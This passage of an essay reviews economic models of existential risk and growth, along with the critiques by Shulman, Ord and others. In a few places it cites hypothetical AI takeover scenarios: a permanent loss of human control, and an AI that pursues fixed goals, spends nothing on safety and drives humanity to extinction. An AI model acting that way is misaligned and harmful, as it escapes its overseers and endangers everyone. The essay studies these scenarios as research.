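The curve is unrealistic in that the planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, while real governments already spend something as risk rises. Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute this to the simple formula. A version in which the first safety measures are extremely effective would remove the problem without changing the long-run results.

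### How well this answers Thorstad

The new model meets Thorstad's objection as he stated it, because technology now raises the hazard directly and the hazard can still eventually fall. But the rewritten equation, δ = δ̄·A^(a−b)·C^b, shows how much this result depends on assuming that b is greater than a. Under that assumption, better technology makes the world safer if consumption stays fixed, because society can put all its new capacity into safety and more than cancel the new danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have in effect assumed that people can control any dangerous technology with resources they will eventually have.

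The assumption that a richer society can make itself safer by spending more is harder to believe for some technologies than for others. A ban on making dangerous pathogens might reduce consumption very little, but it would be hard to catch every group that ignored it. If extra spending can't stop the last such group, society will remain at risk however rich it becomes.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the assumption mainly by considering what happens without it. If b is no greater than a, humanity can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which they regard as another way of destroying civilization. In that case, the speed of growth makes no difference to survival. Aschenbrenner gave much the same reason in 2019 for setting aside his hopeless case. In neither paper is this reason evidence that people can control the technology.

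### When invention itself is the danger

The risk discussed so far is state risk, the danger from living with technology that already exists. Transition risk comes from developing something new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where some of the balls might destroy the civilization that draws them. Jones makes a similar assumption in his "Russian roulette" model, in which each technological advance carries some chance of catastrophe. If transition risk were the only kind, a society that stopped inventing would be safe.

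Trammell and Aschenbrenner add this possibility by multiplying the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, where ζ measures how strongly the hazard responds to the pace of development. Suppose society makes the same discoveries in half the time and takes no extra precautions.

| ζ | Hazard rate during the discoveries | Cumulative risk from them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Does not change |
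| 2 | Quadruples | Doubles |

In Jones's model ζ is 1, so speed doesn't change the total risk. Society draws the same balls from the urn whether it draws quickly or slowly, and can reduce the danger only by taking precautions or by stopping before it draws the later balls. Speed increases the risk when ζ is above 1, which might happen if too many experiments run at once for the people who check them to keep up.

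The case for speed is stronger here too if a planner sets policy, because the planner takes more precautions when the current danger is greater. Once society is already giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + b/(γ − 1), which is 3 when b and γ are both 2. Before society starts making that sacrifice, ζ has to be below 1. The higher limit depends on safeguards that can cover many experiments at no extra cost, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this part of their work "in no sense a thorough study".

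If a particular invention is going to end history, which is a transition risk, Ord is right that advancing progress gains nothing because it brings the end forward too. State risk comes with each year rather than with each invention, so faster progress removes some of the dangerous years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit Ord's 2024 paper, and an earlier book by Bostrom, with making this point informally. They and Ord therefore agree on the logic, and the practical question is how much of the risk is of each kind.

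### What a delay can buy

Slowing down looks better if people use the extra time to make later technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI and agrees that slowing down adds months of state risk without changing transition risk. But he also includes a stock of safety knowledge that protects against every later model.

Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his scenario, developing AI at full speed for 18 months carries a 75% chance that humans lose control of it for good. A company could instead put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow the same development path up to a year later. By then it would own more computing power, so it could match the original pace and still have some left over for safety. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 8% if safety research is productive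 enough. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive it is.

Gan's company speeds up safety relative to everything else, which is the reverse of the counterexample, so this case does not contradict the result about balanced growth. But it shows why a general argument for speed barely applies to a pause that people spend on safety research.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner also knows how dangerous each technology is. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who does not know this and learns both by letting companies expand a technology and by waiting. Expansion is irreversible in their model, so expanding slowly preserves the option to stop if bad news arrives. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far companies can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. But in their model an unused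 technology does no harm, and no background danger gets worse with waiting.

### The safest rate of growth

In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that a growing literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that it can't be perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists, so they look for the rate of technological growth that minimizes cumulative risk.

In 2024 they asked a different question, whether speeding up would lower risk, and their abstract listed the direct danger of rapid development as an exception. In the 2025 version they weigh that danger against the benefits of speed. They find that the safest rate is usually above zero and may be high, because growth brings protective technology sooner and makes people willing to pay more for safety.

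2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”*, a business blog post, quotes the passage that explains when the safest growth rate is finite. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, faster growth adds transition risk while it reduces state risk, and the two effects balance at some speed. That speed is the safest rate, and "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

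Suppose safety policy stays fixed and a stretch of development takes 100 years at today's pace. Existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year. New experiments add another 0.1%, which quadruples if the pace doubles and falls to a quarter if it halves. Cumulative risk over the stretch is lowest at today's pace, at 0.2. At half the pace it is 0.25, because the world spends an extra century exposed to existing dangers. At double the pace it is also 0.25, because the experiments become so much more dangerous.

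In this example the safest pace, as a multiple of today's, is the square root of state risk divided by transition risk. If existing technology were only a hundredth as dangerous as new experiments, the safest pace would still be positive, at a tenth of today's. Trammell guessed in Aschenbrenner's launch thread that stopping growth might remove only a fifth of the current hazard, which would make the safest pace twice today's. If new experiments instead caused four-fifths of the hazard, the safest pace would be half of today's.

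## The case against: rivalry, artificial intelligence and untested assumptions

Most of these results depend on a planner who decides for the whole world. Carl Shulman, an existential-risk researcher, objected in 2020 that this assumes away "approximately all of the problem". He argued that such a planner would spend nothing on detonating nuclear bombs in war, so there would be no nuclear arsenals. The planner would also have spent enough after SARS to stop Covid-19, and would fund clean energy and AI safety far more generously than real governments do.

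Real governments spend too little on safety partly because even the largest country contains only a small fraction of the people it would protect. Politicians also care about their terms of office, and a single voter or donor gains almost nothing by paying for everyone's safety. Conflict also gives states a reason to spend money on things that increase the risk. Shulman argued that the fear of being conquered can drive spending on weapons and risky technology "no matter how high consumption levels are".

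In the model, people trade consumption against safety, and they choose more safety as they get richer because extra consumption matters less to them. A government with a powerful rival also weighs safety against the risk of defeat. Wealth makes its citizens' lives more valuable to them, but it may also make their independence more valuable, and it pays for bigger arsenals. Diminishing returns to consumption don't determine whether wealth will lead such a government to choose more safety or less.

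### Trammell's reply

Trammell agreed that the world spends too little on safety and that modeling rival actors was an important next step. But he thought neglect of future generations mattered substantially more than neglect of other countries. If the United States cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens, he guessed, it would pay perhaps ten times as much to reduce existential risk. If it stopped discounting the future but still cared only about what happened within its borders, it would pay many orders of magnitude more. The planner in the model already discounts the future, so on Trammell's view the problem the model leaves out, neglect of other countries, is the smaller one.

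Even a tenfold shortfall would greatly reduce the chance of survival. Suppose that governments in the 2024 simulation act as if survival were worth a tenth of what the planner thinks. The hazard rate still falls eventually, and faster growth still helps, but the hazard rate peaks about 80 years later and the survival probability drops from about 65% to roughly 10%.

Shulman answered that caring more about the future can make rivalry worse, because it raises the value of controlling what comes next as well as the value of cooperation. He pointed out that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists advocated a preventive war because they feared permanent totalitarianism. He thought effective bargaining among people alive today would capture almost all the benefits of safety, since the threat to their own lives already justifies plenty of spending.

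Trammell accepted that patience could help or hurt in an arms race. He was slightly more worried about companies and regulators tolerating mistakes in AI and biotechnology for the sake of profit, though he said he could easily be persuaded otherwise. Shulman replied that a rational regulator for the whole world would delay a technology with even a 1% chance of destroying society. If so, carelessness on that scale is itself partly a failure of coordination. Shulman's argument is stronger as far as the model is concerned, because Trammell's tenfold estimate covers countries that underspend on safety but not countries that compete by making the world more dangerous.

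In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy can reduce or reverse the benefit of growth, and they cite later work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that current policy is far from optimal. They then put the burden of proof on people who want to slow down, writing that a slowdown lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the safety that wealth would have brought. They call for research on how policy toward risky technology goes wrong, but they don't model competing states, so Shulman's objection applies to the new model as much as to the old one.

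### AI may arrive first

The growth boost in the 2019 draft takes centuries to produce its benefit, but forecasts of when AI will outperform people at every economically valuable task range from 2027 to 2047 in the collection by Growiec and Prettner (2026), *The Economics of p(doom)*. Aschenbrenner's own 2024 forecast was among the earliest, and the latest came from a survey of AI researchers.

Ordinary growth can't make people much more cautious even by the latest of these dates. If growth rose from 2% to 4% for one year, people would be about 2% richer. With γ at 1.5, that would raise their concern for safety by about 1%. Even an extra percentage point of growth every year for two decades would raise that concern by only about 10%.

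In Leopold's thread, Holness-Tofts conceded that AI might arrive before the benefits of faster growth do, but suggested that early AI would probably come with very fast growth, which could compress the whole curve into decades. This is mathematically possible. In the 2024 simulation, the hazard rate eventually halves about every 170 years, so if technology grew ten times as fast, it would halve about every 17. But AI would cause most of that growth, so people would become rich during or after the dangerous transition.

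A reader, riceissa, raised arguments by two writers on AI risk, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Dai argues that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower growth would give safety researchers time to catch up. Yudkowsky argues that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and gains more from extra computing power. In the 2019 draft's terms, λ would be higher for AI capabilities than for safety. If λ is 0.9 for capabilities and 0.5 for safety, quadrupling the researchers in both fields makes capabilities advance about 3.5 times as fast but safety only twice as fast.

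Holness-Tofts answered that safety depends on the resources people put into it, and that a poor and reckless society might waste any extra time. He later added that money for AI safety seemed to come from richer people than money for AI capabilities, much of which came indirectly from advertising and consumer products. This comparison is a weak test of the Kuznets curve, since the main funder he named, Open Philanthropy, already cared about existential risk. He had no direct answer to Yudkowsky. In their review, Snodin wrote that anyone who was sure Yudkowsky was right probably couldn't learn much from the model.

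Starting from Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, riceissa put man-made risk over the next century at about 19% and guessed that stopping growth would cut it to between 0.3% and 4%, mainly by preventing dangerous AI. Trammell replied that most of the 19% comes from technologies that don't exist yet, so stopping growth would have little effect on today's hazard rate.

Both can be right, because a halt might barely change this year's risk and still avoid most of this century's. At Trammell's illustrative risk of 0.8% per century, a world frozen at today's technology would last about 12,500 years on average. Permanent stagnation would then be much safer for people alive today and their grandchildren, but it would eventually be fatal.

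AI could also take over decisions about safety. Growiec and Prettner use Aschenbrenner's original hazard equation and suppose that an AI runs the economy with goals it fixed before anyone realized that growth was raising the risk. The AI keeps increasing output and spends nothing on safety, and people can no longer buy protection even if they have grown rich enough to want it. The hazard therefore keeps rising, and extinction becomes certain in the long run.

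### Pethokoukis's case for accelerating AI

Pethokoukis used the paper in Faster, please! to argue against slowing AI. He imagined that developing AI safely takes ten steps, and wrote that finishing them in five years rather than 20 means less time exposed to danger. That depends on where the danger comes from. If every year spent on the steps carries a 0.5% risk, finishing in five years cuts the total risk from about 9.5% to 2.5%. If each step carries a one-off risk of 1%, the total is about 9.6% at either speed. And if researchers need most of the 20 years to learn how to take the last steps safely, hurrying makes catastrophe more likely.

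He also considers a speedup in AI alone, while the 2024 result concerns technology as a whole. A defender could reply that AI will speed up all research, including research on vaccines and other protections. That would make the acceleration more balanced, but only if people can already control the AI that does the research.

Pethokoukis is more careful in the body of his article than in his conclusion. He distinguishes a broad slowdown from targeted regulation and lists several of Aschenbrenner's proposals, including tighter security at AI companies and an international nonproliferation regime. He also reports Aschenbrenner's warning that racing to superintelligence under international competition would be extremely risky. But the passage he presents as a quotation from the paper ends with a sentence about managing risks "as we advance" that isn't in the December 2024 draft. The paper's wording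 supports his advice about AI less than his readers would think.

### When economists treat a halt as safe

The assumption that makes rich people cautious, that γ is above 1, also makes AI a poor gamble for them. Under this assumption, extra wealth can improve life only up to a limit, while extinction destroys everything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this "casts doubt on the value of speeding technological development" if faster development adds risk. They reply that faster development usually reduces risk, so it doesn't require trading safety for wealth.

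In "The AI Dilemma" (2024), Jones asked what one-time chance of killing everyone people should accept in return for AI that raises growth to 10% a year. If γ is well above 1, they should accept only a very small one. The main exception is AI that also helps people live much longer, because longer lives and the risk of death are measured in the same units. Someone who wouldn't risk death for more consumption might risk it for a much lower chance of dying from disease.

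Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and might grow by 30% with one, but a takeover kills everyone immediately if the AI has the wrong goals. The table shows the largest risk of immediate extinction that their planner would accept at a discount rate of 3%. The last column shows the result when a year of life is worth four years of consumption, the ratio Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their 2024 simulation.

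| γ | Growiec and Prettner | Year of life worth four years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 11% |

The columns differ so much because they assume different starting levels of consumption. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, so almost no gain could justify risking it. (Their text gives the tolerable risk in this case as 0.0028%, but their table shows 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) Their conclusion that a higher γ makes people less willing to gamble holds in both columns, but their finding that almost no risk is acceptable holds in only one.

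Growiec and Prettner also assume that a world without AI carries no existential risk, the kind of assumption that Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject in the 2025 version. If that world instead faced a hazard of 0.1% a year, and AI with the right goals would end it, then with γ at 1.5 their planner would accept a risk of about 3.5% instead of 0.28%. With a discount rate of 0.2%, the planner would accept a risk of about one in three.

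Growiec and Prettner write in a footnote that a small, constant background risk wouldn't change their results qualitatively, as long as society discounts the future. That is correct if the risk is the same with or without AI. Their conclusion would change only if AI removed that risk, and nobody knows whether it would.

A temporary delay is also much less dangerous than giving up AI forever. Waiting 20 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year carries about a 2% chance of catastrophe. If people used that time to lower the risk from AI by more than about two percentage points, humanity would be more likely to survive.

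Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and asks what protection is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual output per person. How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones multiplies three cautious guesses: a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, the risk is 1%, and a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. The product, 1.8%, is roughly the share of national output to spend.

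Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The simulations ignore future generations. He chose the ranges for these values himself, and nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. But his result supports Aschenbrenner's claim that even selfish people have good reason to pay for protection. It also suggests that real governments spend far less on protection than the planner would.

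### Does wealth buy safety?

Snodin and Holness-Tofts concluded that the original paper should shift people's views only a little. They considered four of its lessons robust. Richer people have reason to spend more on preserving their future. Adjusting safety spending over time can sometimes allow survival where spending a fixed share would make catastrophe certain. A simple model can produce a time of perils without many guesses about particular technologies. And if growth is inevitable and its effect on risk never changes direction, someone unsure of that direction might as well speed up growth, because humanity is doomed anyway if growth is harmful. This last argument can't support the Kuznets curve, because in the curve the effect does change direction.

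The two reviewers were less confident that faster growth lowers total risk, or that the scale effect determines humanity's fate. Both claims depend on a hazard equation with little evidence behind it. Its parameters are fixed, but safety technology might become more effective over time, or people might switch to less dangerous products. Neither reviewer had a background in economics, and Trammell, who supervised the original research, advised them. Their review came before the new models. The 2024 version includes more general results that don't depend on one exact formula, which partly addresses the criticism of the hazard equation, but it doesn't supply the missing data.

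The first robust lesson is about what richer societies should spend, and there is little evidence on what they do spend. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020, or roughly a ten-thousandth of 1% of world output. They consider this a great underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation and much of the spending on smaller disasters that also protects against larger ones. They also argue that the share has risen over time, since hardly anyone had thought of man-made extinction 300 years ago. But people also spend more on a danger once they discover it, so the rise doesn't show that wealth was the cause.

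Impatient_Longtermist (2025) claims in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* that spending on AI safety alone is more than a thousand times too low by Jones's standard. The figure comes from a forum post written with the help of AI and is at best a rough guide. Even if it is right, it shows only the size of the shortfall, and a test of the Kuznets curve would need to show whether the shortfall shrinks as countries get richer.

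The value people place on their own lives is a more direct test. In the 2019 draft's example, quadrupling consumption makes a year of life worth ten times as much in dollars. If that is realistic, the pay people demand for dangerous work should rise faster than their incomes. But even if it does, that would show only that individuals become more cautious, not that their governments can agree to disarm.

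For the same reason, cleaner air in rich countries is limited evidence for an existential-risk Kuznets curve. A city that cuts its smog gets most of the benefit itself. Climate change is a closer analogy to existential risk, because each country pays for its own cuts while the whole world benefits. Shulman blames conflict and failed bargaining for the slow response to climate change.

Covid-19 showed that rich societies will make large sacrifices once a danger is obvious. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. But Shulman pointed out that governments had failed to prepare for a pandemic even after the SARS outbreak. Most of the sacrifice came after people had started dying, which would be too late to prevent extinction.
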